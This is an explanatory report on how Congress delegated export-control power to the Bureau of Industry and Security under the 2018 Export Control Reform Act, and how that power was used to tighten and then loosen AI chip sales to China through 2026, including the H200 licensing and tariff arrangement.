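# Congress, the Bureau of Industry and Security and AI chip export controls since 2018

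## What power over exports did Congress give the executive in 2018?

Export controls are legal limits on sending goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to restrict sales of the advanced chips needed to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, mainly to keep those chips from China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and administers the rules. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which covers "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The act gave the president a general power over exports of these items without naming any AI chip, and officials later chose the chips, countries and conditions. In 2025 and 2026 the executive used the same power to relax the chip rules and then to tighten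 some of them again, while members of Congress tried to write limits into law.

### A power on loan from Congress

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations, so the executive needs authority from Congress to control dual-use exports. Khawam's *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026) traces the president's authority over these exports to statutes, chiefly ECRA. Opponents of recent chip bills argue that the president has his own foreign-affairs powers under Article II. That argument looks weak for dual-use trade, because Congress has passed four comprehensive statutes since 1949, each resetting what the executive may do. The Constitution also limits Congress by forbidding any tax or duty on exports. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), this is why American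 limits on exports have taken the form of bans and quantity restrictions.

Congress first let the president control exports of military equipment in 1940, and it added civilian goods in 1942. Comprehensive but temporary statutes followed in 1949, 1969 and 1979. From 1976, Congress repeatedly let the authority run out, and each time the president kept the controls going under emergency law. The Export Administration Act of 1979 lapsed in 1994, was revived for ten months from November 2000, and expired for the last time on 20 August 2001. Three days earlier, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Administration Act of 1979 Reauthorization* (2002), President George W. Bush had continued the regulations under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. The regulations remained under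 that act for another 17 years, although a Senate committee had already called it a "poor instrument" for indefinite use in *Senate Report 107-10*. The committee objected that the act carried lower penalties and that litigants had challenged the secrecy of licensing files in court.

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) became law on 13 August 2018 as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, for fiscal 2019. Ed Royce, the California Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had put forward the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 5040* (2018) at a committee meeting that April. He told colleagues that the bill would close gaps through which "cutting-edge technology like artificial intelligence and advanced semiconductors" could reach potential adversaries such as Beijing. The law firm Akin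 Gump's guide, *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, attributes the act to worry about critical technologies reaching China and the wish for a permanent legal basis for BIS's rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

ECRA has no expiry date, so presidents don't have to ask Congress to renew the power. How much control Congress lost by this is debatable, because presidents had used emergency law whenever the old statutes lapsed. But lawmakers also left out of ECRA two smaller checks that the 1979 act had contained. Under that act, controls imposed for foreign-policy reasons had to be renewed every year, with a report to Congress justifying each extension, and the commerce secretary had to testify about them at least once a year.

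### What the act delegates

ECRA now forms most of chapter 58 of title 50 in the U.S. Code, *Export Control Reform* (2019). Its central grant, in section 4812, is short. The president "shall control" three kinds of movement:

- exports, which take an item out of the United States;
- re-exports, which take it from one foreign country to another;
- in-country transfers, which change its user or its use within one foreign country.

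If a Malaysian company buys a server full of American chips, the president's power covers the original sale, a later shipment to China and a resale within Malaysia. It applies to foreign persons as well as American ones. The 2018 law also had the president control what Americans did anywhere in the world to support certain weapons programmes and foreign military intelligence services. Congress broadened the second category in 2022, and the current section, *Authority of the President* in the U.S. Code, covers foreign military, security or intelligence services.

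Section 4813 assigns tasks under this grant to the commerce secretary, who acts on the president's behalf and consults the departments of State, Defense and Energy. The secretary must keep a list of controlled items and a list of foreign persons who threaten national security, require licences, and create exceptions where warranted. A final paragraph adds any other action "necessary to carry out" the act that no law prohibits. BIS does this work, but the power belongs to the president, who can have others direct the work. BIS (2026) announced a new chip rule in November 2026 and described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

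Congress set goals for export controls in section 4811. The executive should restrict items that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential where that would harm American security. It should preserve the military's qualitative edge and promote human rights. It should also use controls only after fully considering their economic effects, keep American firms competitive in world markets, and limit unilateral controls on goods that buyers can easily get elsewhere. Officials may use the power only to further all these objectives together. That condition is demanding on paper, but the goals conflict in practice, so an administration can find support in the list for banning a chip as readily as for allowing its sale.

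Section 4817 came closest to what Royce had described. It requires the president to run a continuing process, across several departments, to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. The commerce secretary must then control them and, with some exceptions, require at least a licence for countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. China is one of these countries. In November 2018 BIS asked for public comment on 14 broad categories, including AI and microprocessor technology. Members of Congress complained that progress was slow. The controls on such technologies that the Congressional Research Service listed as of June 2021 were narrow. They included software for analysing satellite and aerial imagery and technology for finishing wafers at the 5-nanometre production stage, but covered no AI chips. The identification process must include public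 comment, whereas BIS can add an item to its control list under section 4813 without it.

That freedom comes from section 4821, which exempts almost everything done under ECRA from the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that governs how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them. BIS can therefore issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before BIS has considered public comments. A company that thinks BIS has misread the statute also cannot bring the usual lawsuit under that Act.

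The federal appeals court in Washington showed in July 2022 how little judicial review remains. Changji Esquel, a company with a spinning mill in Xinjiang, had sued after the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, the register of foreign parties that generally may not receive American exports, over alleged forced labour. The company denied the allegation and argued that Congress had authorised listings for threats such as weapons proliferation and terrorism, but had mentioned human rights only elsewhere in the act. Judge Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo*, wrote for the court that the catch-all paragraph of section 4813 comfortably covered the listing. To win, a challenger must show that the agency plainly broke a "clear and mandatory" prohibition, and an ordinary misreading of the statute is not enough. Quoting an earlier judge, Katsas called such a claim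 "essentially a Hail Mary pass", and he gave the agency further deference because the case touched foreign affairs. The court was ruling on a preliminary injunction, so it decided only that the company was unlikely to succeed, and the separate due-process claim was not before it. But the reasoning would protect a decision to loosen a control about as well as a decision to impose one.

One of the few clear prohibitions in ECRA concerns fees. Under section 4815(c), "No fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of an application for a licence or other authorisation. The words "in connection with" may cover more than charges that BIS itself levies. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) found no court decision interpreting them, which leaves open whether the 25% tariff that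 the administration imposed in January 2026 on some chips bound for China breaks the ban.

### One application, from chip to decision

Suppose an American exporter wants to ship Nvidia H200 processors, which are powerful AI chips, to a cloud company in China. The exporter first has to classify them using BIS's Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code and a technical description. The entry for advanced AI chips is 3A090. Whether a chip falls under it depends largely on total processing performance, a measure of computing power that BIS calculates by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 8,000. BIS set both the formula and the threshold by regulation, and ECRA contains neither. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the criteria the agency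 had published a year earlier.

Whether a chip needs a licence also depends on its destination, under rules that Congress did not vote on. The EAR sort countries into groups, and group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo. China is in it, so the H200 shipment needs a licence. For other destinations, the requirements have changed repeatedly. In June 2026 eCFR's *Regional stability*, part of the government's continuously updated online text of the EAR, still showed a licence requirement for the top class of AI chips to every country in the world. That requirement was left over from the Diffusion Rule of January 2025, although BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule's new compliance requirements. The mismatch confused exporters. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes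 the guidance BIS then issued, under which a buyer headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau needs a licence even when it operates somewhere else. The rules changed again on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS restored licence requirements for three country groups and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-headquartered buyers.

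After an exporter applies for a license, BIS has nine days to take a first step, such as asking for more information or referring the case to other departments. State, Defense and Energy may review any application. A department that gives no recommendation within 30 days counts as having no objection, though several events can pause this period. If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency committee, chosen by the commerce secretary, decides. A dissenting department can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a board of cabinet members, and finally to the president, who has no deadline. Most of this process comes from a 1995 executive order. In ECRA, Congress only expressed the view that licensing should be consistent with that order, and added that the first committee may decide cases about emerging or foundational technology by majority vote.

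BIS probably has the most discretion in setting the licence review policy, which determines what reviewers look for. It normally refuses applications under a "presumption of denial", which some lawyers treat as an effective ban, and decides on the facts under "case-by-case review". The H200 was subject to a presumption of denial for China until January 2026, when BIS (2026) opened case-by-case review to chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, if the exporter met certain conditions. The H200 kept its place on the control list and still needed a licence, but BIS might now approve exports that it would almost certainly have refused before.

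Overall, BIS rarely denies export license applications outright. In 2019, before any of the chip rules, it reviewed 32,993 applications for physical goods, approved about 85%, returned about 13% without action and denied just over 1%. Those figures understate the effect of the controls, because exporters who expect a denial often do not apply.

Section 4813(a)(15) also lets BIS act without publishing a rule, by telling a person "individually by specific notice" that an export needs a licence. A letter to one manufacturer can immediately impose a licence requirement on a chip that falls below every threshold on the control list. BIS does not have to consult the public first, and paragraph (15) does not require it to publish the letter.

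### What Congress kept

Most of the powers that Congress reserved in ECRA are rights to information. The president must notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee in advance of any proposed change to the EAR and explain the reasons, but the act sets no minimum notice period and the committees cannot block the change. The commerce secretary must report to Congress on the whole system by 31 December each year and on emerging technologies at least every 180 days. Individual licence files are withheld from the public, but committees of jurisdiction can obtain them at the request of either the chair or the senior member of the minority party, so a president's allies in the majority cannot block access. Members who receive confidential files may not release them unless the full committee decides that secrecy is against the national interest.

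For a small group of countries, two departments must notify three congressional committees at least 30 days before certain export licences are issued. This applies where the secretary of state has found that a government repeatedly supports terrorism and that the goods could add significantly to its military potential or its ability to support terrorism. China is not on the terrorism list. For the countries that are, the act requires notice but gives Congress no vote, whereas the separate law on arms sales sets out a procedure for Congress to disapprove.

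The *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) added another reporting duty in August 2025. BIS must report every year on applications to supply companies that are located in arms-embargoed countries and appear on the Entity List or a companion list of military end users. The report tells the committees the applicant, item, end user, estimated value and decision for each application. It would not include a sale to a Chinese cloud company on neither list, and it comes after the fact.

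Congress also has tools that come from outside ECRA. Committees can summon officials to hearings, and appropriators decide how many licensing officers and investigators BIS can afford. The fee ban gives appropriators more influence, since BIS cannot fund its licensing work by charging applicants. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 allows Congress to cancel a new regulation by joint resolution, with a fast-track procedure in the Senate if members act in time. ECRA does not prevent this, because the exemption in section 4821 covers provisions of title 5 only up to section 706, and the Congressional Review Act begins at section 801. The Act applies to general rules, however, so Congress probably cannot use it to cancel a single licence or a letter to one company. The president can also veto the resolution, and will rarely sign one that cancels a rule the administration has just issued.

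Congress's remaining option is to pass a new statute, as it has done against the executive before. Khawam recounts that lawmakers who were worried about technology reaching China used the defence act for fiscal 1999 to reclassify commercial satellites as defence articles and move control over their export from the Commerce Department to the State Department. Congress could set a chip threshold or ban sales to a named country in the same way, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

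## How did BIS use that power on AI chips up to January 2025?

BIS first used ECRA to restrict AI chips as a class on 7 October 2022. It widened the restrictions in October 2023, in December 2024 and twice in January 2025, during President Biden's last week in office. It issued the main rules as interim final rules, and Congress did not vote on any of them.

### The first thresholds

The October 2022 rule created entry 3A090 on the Commerce Control List, which covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. Its computing power score (trillions of operations a second times bit length) had to reach 4,800, and its interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, had to reach 600 gigabytes a second counting both directions. Developers train large AI models on thousands of linked chips, so a fast processor with slow links is less useful to them.

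Exporting chips that met both tests to China now required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse. Under foreign direct product rules, BIS applied the same requirement to chips made abroad with certain American software or technology. Otherwise the rule would have missed most of the chips it was meant to cover, since Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but has them made in Taiwan. The rule also restricted chipmaking equipment, parts for Chinese supercomputers and the help that Americans could give to advanced chip factories in China. It tightened the limits on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List.

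BIS argued that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. It added that exporters could not tell which buyers were harmless because of China's policy of merging civilian and military research. BIS cited ECRA as its authority and relied on the act's exemption from the usual rule-making procedure. The equipment controls took effect on 7 October and the chip controls on 21 October. The public had until 12 December to comment, but BIS later moved the deadline to 31 January 2023. By then BIS had extended the controls to Macau.

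In the part of the rule on chipmaking equipment, BIS also had to choose between two routes that Congress had provided. It wrote that it would not use the process for emerging and foundational technologies (section 1758 of ECRA, which is section 4817 in the U.S. Code), which includes a public comment period, because of the "urgent need" to counter China's actions. Instead, it used its general power to add items to the control list. Congress had written the section 1758 process for this kind of technology, which had worried sponsors of the 2018 act.

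### Nvidia's chips and the 2023 rule

For example, Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, was 4% above the limit for computing power and exactly at the limit for interconnect speed, 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's data sheet lists 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992. The 8-bit figure, 624 trillion, gives the same result. The sheet also lists figures twice as high for a shortcut that skips zeros in the data, but BIS told exporters to ignore these.

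Nvidia had a replacement on sale in China within weeks. The A800 differed from the A100 only in its interconnect, which ran at 400 gigabytes a second, according to Lenovo Press, part of a company that sold servers containing the chip. Its computing score was still 4,992, but its interconnect was too slow to reach the rule's second limit, so it needed no licence under 3A090. An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters in November 2022, in a report carried by The Express Tribune, that the chip met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". Reprogramming mattered because the rule also covered any chip that a user could reprogram to reach the limit.

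BIS closed this gap on 17 October 2023, a year and ten days after the first rule. BIS wrote that it had learned of further chips with "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. It dropped the interconnect test and kept the measure of computing power, now called total processing performance. It also added performance density, which is that score divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip. The new rule had two classes:

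- The top class covered chips with a total processing performance of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
- The lower class covered chips scoring from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The A800 scored 4,992, which put it in the top class regardless of the speed of its links. Nvidia (2023) told investors that the rule covered the A100, the A800, the newer H100 and its version for China, the H800, as well as the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers. Exporters could still send chips in the lower class to China without a licence if they notified BIS first and it raised no objection within 25 days.

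The 2023 rule also required licences for many more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, because BIS had seen reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. BIS would normally approve sales to countries not under an arms embargo. A company headquartered in China now needed a licence wherever it operated. A companion rule, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), revised the limits on chipmaking equipment.

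BIS set 17 November as the effective date and asked for comments by 18 December, a deadline it later extended. But on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the limits applied to its data-centre chips immediately, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*.

Nvidia then designed the H20 for the new limits. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives it 296 trillion operations a second and a density of 2.9. At 8 bits an operation, its total processing performance is 2,368. The top class requires either 4,800, or 1,600 with a higher density than the H20's. The chip also falls outside the lower class, because its performance is 32 points under the 2,400 required by the first test and its density is under the 3.2 required by the second. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, described Nvidia in *Nvidia's New China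 AI Chips* as "perfectly straddling the line". It also calculated that one of the new China chips would be over 20% faster than the H100 at inference, meaning running a trained language model. Inference depends heavily on how quickly a processor can read its memory. The H20 had 96 gigabytes of fast memory, and the 2023 thresholds did not measure memory.

Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a licence until 2025. The episode is fair evidence that delegating chip rules to BIS is useful but has limits. If Congress had written the 600-gigabyte test into a statute, only another act could have removed it, and the A800 might have stayed on sale for years. But BIS could only respond to chips it had seen, and publishing an exact threshold gave Nvidia's engineers a target to design around.

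Companies had complained about how quickly BIS acted. BIS received 43 comments on the 2022 rule, and several commenters asked it to consult industry before acting. It replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts and equipment, and that ECRA allowed it to impose controls without first proposing them. In response to the comments, BIS later simplified the performance calculation, which exporters had found ambiguous, and replaced a catch-all clause with a list of named product categories.

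### Memory and foreign machines

On 2 December 2024, BIS imposed a country-wide control on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists this as the first of eight major actions in the two rules BIS issued that day. The control made it harder for Chinese firms such as Huawei to build their own AI processors. It did not stop sales of the H20, because it exempted memory already packaged with a processor.

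The same interim final rule extended American licensing to more chipmaking machines made abroad, using the foreign direct product approach from 2022. BIS exempted exports from the Netherlands, Japan and some other countries because it expected them to run their own controls. CSIS (2025) explains that Washington needed other countries' help because firms in the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan control steps in chip production that American rules alone cannot fully close off. ECRA lets BIS claim authority over foreign-made goods, but enforcing that claim depends heavily on other governments. BIS issued the second rule of 2 December, which added companies to the Entity List, as a final rule without asking for comments.

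### The Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump returned to office, BIS, which had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to particular countries, began rationing them across most of the world. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the Diffusion Rule, required a licence for every destination. Exceptions divided the world into three tiers. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* says 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Canada, were exempt from the caps. About 120 countries faced limits on quantity, and adversaries including China and Russia could not buy the chips.

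BIS set the limits in total processing performance, the same unit as in 2023. A country in the middle tier could receive chips with a combined score of up to 790 million through 2027. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the cap was equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s. A buyer could also order the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and those did not count towards the national cap. Cloud companies that met security standards could apply for authorisation to build larger data centres.

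BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also added a control on the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The control's threshold was 10^26 operations used in training. Models with published weights were exempt.

BIS argued that earlier controls had left room for diversion through third countries, and that a worldwide system would keep the most powerful AI in places with adequate security. It also presented the rule as a way to spread AI, writing in *Advanced Compute Resources* that the changes would create "secure ecosystems for the responsible diffusion and use of AI". The idea was that a government wanting more chips would have a reason to accept American security conditions.

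Nvidia objected that officials had drafted the rule in secret and without proper legislative review. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' lobby, complained that BIS had rushed it out just before a change of president, with little input from companies. In April 2025 a group of Republican senators asked the commerce secretary to withdraw it, arguing that middle-tier countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. The senators' objection was probably the strongest, because a cap works only while buyers lack a good alternative, and making countries wait for American chips gives them more reason to look for one.

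The rule's timetable made it easy to undo. It took effect on 13 January, according to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). But companies did not have to comply until 15 May, the day comments closed, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). A few of the data-centre requirements would not apply for a year. The new administration therefore had almost four months to decide what to do before most of the rule applied to anyone, and it announced that it would not enforce the rule.

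BIS issued another interim final rule that week, covering foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. In 2024 investigators had found a component made by TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, inside a Huawei AI processor, although TSMC was not allowed to supply Huawei. BIS had previously relied on foundries to notice suspicious customers, but the new rule required them to presume that any chip made with an advanced process was a restricted AI chip. A foundry could overcome the presumption if the chip's designer was on an approved list, or if a trusted packaging company confirmed that the chip had too few transistors to be restricted.

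### What Congress did meanwhile

Congress's chip legislation in these years dealt with subsidies. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided more than $50 billion over six years for American chip research and manufacturing, according to GAO, the auditor that works for Congress. On exports, members mostly wrote letters and held hearings, and most of the pressure was for tougher rules. In September 2023, after Huawei released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip, House Republicans including Michael McCaul, chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, urged BIS to punish Huawei and its supplier. In a review of BIS published that December, McCaul argued that the agency approved too many sales to China.

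McCaul's main proposal was the ENFORCE Act, which would have given BIS more power. He introduced it in May 2024 with Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China. Its sponsors believed that BIS could stop exports of AI chips but had no clear authority over the AI systems that run on them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee warned in a summary that an American company could sell its most powerful system to China without applying for a licence. The bill would have let BIS require licences for such systems and regulate Americans' work on them abroad. For example, BIS could have made AI companies run security checks before working with laboratories linked to the Chinese military. Krishnamoorthi, quoted in the trade newsletter WTTL, said that without the bill, AI technology could enable a cyberattack on the United States. The Foreign Affairs Committee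 approved the bill in May 2024, but Congress never passed it.

BIS controlled model weights in January 2025 anyway, under ECRA as it stood. Either the gap the sponsors described was smaller than they thought, or BIS was reading the statute too broadly. No court ruled on the question, because the control never reached its compliance date.

The record mostly supports the claim that Congress wanted BIS to do more, not to have less discretion. The ENFORCE Act would have allowed BIS to control AI systems "without requiring BIS to do so", and the committee praised this flexibility in its summary. But the claim fits McCaul and his allies better than Congress as a whole. In the one comment from a member of Congress that BIS described in its 2023 rule, the member asked BIS to keep the 2022 controls focused, after a constituent complained that they were too broad and would hand sales to Chinese competitors.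 McCaul also criticized how BIS used its discretion in his review, even though his bill would have expanded it. He and his co-sponsors worried that BIS was doing too little, and their bill would not have stopped a later administration from relaxing the existing chip controls.

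## How were the controls reversed in 2025 and 2026 without a new law?

After President Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration both loosened and tightened the chip controls, using powers Congress had already delegated. It stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, blocked and then allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, and later allowed sales of the far more powerful H200 there. In November 2026 it tightened the rules on overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

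### Setting aside the Diffusion Rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. It called the Biden administration's policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

The press release did not change the regulation's text. The Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect a year later, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision that Senator Elizabeth Warren had requested. The department had published two versions of the release, one saying that it had "announced" a rescission and the other that it had "initiated" one. The department told GAO that it had only begun the process.

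GAO had to decide whether the announcement was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. Commerce argued that it was not, because the announcement was only a first step and told the public how the department would use its discretion over enforcement. GAO agreed that the planned rescission was not yet final, but found that the refusal to enforce was final and applied to every exporter, so Commerce should have submitted it to Congress. GAO rejected the court test for final agency action that Commerce had relied on, because that test governs when a private party can sue, whereas the Act concerns Congress's own oversight. The decision gave members of Congress grounds to seek a vote against the non-enforcement policy, but Trump could have vetoed the result, and GAO cannot make BIS enforce a rule.

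BIS took 18 months to remove most of the Diffusion Rule's text. After saying that it meant to rescind parts of the rule, it sent a draft to the White House budget office for review on 26 February 2026. It withdrew the draft on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' blog post *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in the interim final rule that also restricted remote access. Morrison Foerster explains that this eliminated several licence exceptions and the control on model weights. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and an exception for chip manufacturing.

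### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay just under the 2023 thresholds, but in April 2025 the administration blocked its sale to China. It told Nvidia directly that the chip now needed a licence, which ECRA allows through individual notices, and left the thresholds unchanged. In July it reversed the decision and said it would allow sales. In August, news outlets reported that Nvidia and its competitor AMD had agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales in China.

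Beijing then told Chinese companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns. Khawam thinks it more likely that China wanted to protect its own chipmakers and hold out for better American chips. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the U.S. government received 25%, but he did not specify what the 25% applied to. He said the same approach would apply to AMD, Intel and others. The White House later explained that the government would collect the money as a tariff when the chips arrived from factories in Taiwan, and that the chips would go through a security review in the United States.

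The announcement did not change the licensing rules or impose a tariff. In January 2026, the administration changed the rules through a BIS regulation and imposed a tariff through a presidential proclamation.

### How the January 2026 arrangement works

On 15 January BIS moved the H200, AMD's similar MI325X and less powerful chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. It did so in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a final rule that it issued without inviting comments, again relying on ECRA's exemption. The chip had to be on sale in the United States already, and the exporter had to certify several things:

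- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau would be no more than 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The exports would not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users.
- An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States would test the chips there before export, although it could test a sample from each batch.
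- The buyer would screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

Applicants also had to list any remote users who were in China, Russia or six other places, or whose parent companies were. BIS expected only about 100 more applications a year.

The day before, Trump had signed Proclamation 11,002 under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The proclamation put a 25% tariff on a narrow class of advanced chips, including the H200 and MI325X. It exempted chips for American data centres, research, startups, public bodies and many other domestic uses.

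The two measures depend on each other. BIS offers case-by-case review only for chips exported from the United States, and kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped to China from other countries. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore has to enter the United States and be tested there to be eligible. When it enters, the importer owes the tariff. If Nvidia could ship the chip directly from Taiwan to China, no American import duty would apply.

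BIS had approved licences for 879,868 of these chips by 11 May 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures reported in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026). Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million chips in 21 applications, so BIS allowed about a quarter. Khawam had written in March that the 50% cap would let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, roughly twice the number that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. The approvals came close to that figure within four months. The approved chips were not necessarily all delivered. Nvidia described its shipments as "limited", and said in November that they had stopped.

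### Is the 25% charge legal?

The Congressional Research Service examined three possible legal problems in March 2026 and found each of them open to argument.

ECRA prohibits any fee "in connection with" an application for an export licence. Critics can argue that the tariff is such a fee, and that collecting it under a different statute doesn't avoid the ban. They can point out that the president and BIS acted within a day of each other, and that the tariff applies to the same chips that BIS had just made easier to export. Supporters can reply that the tariff is not tied to licences, because it might also apply to some chips that stay in the United States and would not apply to a chip made in America and sold to China.

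The Supreme Court held in 1976 that section 232 allows a president to impose licence fees and duties. In February 2026 it ruled that emergency law does not authorise tariffs, and contrasted that law with section 232, which does. Section 232 therefore clearly permits some tariffs, but it is less clear whether the tariff on China-bound chips adjusts imports at all. The commerce secretary had found that America makes too few chips and depends on foreign suppliers. Taxing chips that enter the country for testing and then leave for China does little to address either problem, and the reported revenue deal with Nvidia and AMD came about four months before the secretary's findings. The Congressional Research Service suggests that critics could describe the policy as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs". Defenders can answer that a company could avoid the tariff by making its China-bound chips in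 the United States, which would increase domestic production. They can also cite the courts' traditional deference to presidents on section 232, although a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Loper Bright*, may have weakened it.

The Constitution's Export Clause bans taxes on exports, and the Supreme Court has applied it to more than direct charges on the goods. The Court has struck down taxes on bills of lading (the shipping documents for a cargo) and on marine insurance for exports, but has allowed general taxes that exporters pay along with everyone else, such as a tax on corporate income. The administration's best argument is that it collects the money on import and that the tariff does not exactly match exports to China. The opposing argument is that the chips would not enter the country if BIS didn't require American testing, so the tariff burdens them because they are going to be exported.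 A charge can be constitutional if it pays for a government service, but the administration does not appear to have claimed this, and a percentage of a chip's value would be an odd way to price such a service.

The administration looks most vulnerable on the fee ban, because Trump announced the payment as a condition of permission to sell. The constitutional objection would matter more if it succeeded, because Congress could amend ECRA or section 232 to allow the charge but cannot authorise a tax that the Export Clause forbids.

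A court may never decide these legal questions. Someone with a direct legal interest would have to sue. The chipmakers are the obvious candidates, but they might win back the 25% and then lose their licences. In January 2026 two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in a Delaware state court for access to its records, arguing that ECRA bars the payments. They did not ask the court to cancel the arrangement. As of 23 March 2026, the Congressional Research Service had described no other lawsuit over the H200 arrangement.

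### The case for selling, and the replies

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the main argument for the new policy. In Khawam's summary, he argued that it was better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips, which would preserve American leverage, than for controls to push China to develop its own. On this view, strict controls had cost American companies revenue and helped the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon gain market share. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the safeguards, telling Congress in February 2026 that Nvidia "must live with" the detailed licence terms.

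Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, doubted that anyone could enforce those terms. They warned of "significant verification challenges", because a buyer can move chips once they are inside China, and the most likely buyers have documented relationships with the Chinese military. The approved buyers do include four companies that the Defense Department has identified as having ties to the military: Tencent (150,000 chips), Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000). This doesn't prove that the military has used any of the chips. But the American laboratory tests confirm only how powerful a chip is, so the government relies heavily on exporters and buyers to report how it is used after delivery.

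Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that the United States should ban all AI chip exports to China, because no policy that allows sales can both be enforceable and protect American security.

Sacks's argument depends on Chinese companies buying American chips in place of Chinese ones, which Beijing has tried to prevent. It told large technology companies to pause their H200 orders in December 2025. It later gave some of them conditional approval, reportedly on the understanding that they would also buy domestic chips. If that continues, American sales will add to China's computing power without taking much business from Huawei. McGuire considers Beijing's reluctance a negotiating tactic, because Chinese AI companies are badly short of chips. If so, the potential revenue is real, but the controls had also been slowing China down. The critics have the stronger argument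 on enforcement. It is harder to judge whether selling chips gives Washington leverage, because Washington has not yet tried to use the H200 to win a specific concession.

### The November 2026 rule and who controls the power

BIS had long left a gap for companies that rent chips. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces it to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that the EAR do not cover supplying computing power through the cloud. BIS repeated this view in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore use a data centre abroad to run its work on chips it could not import.

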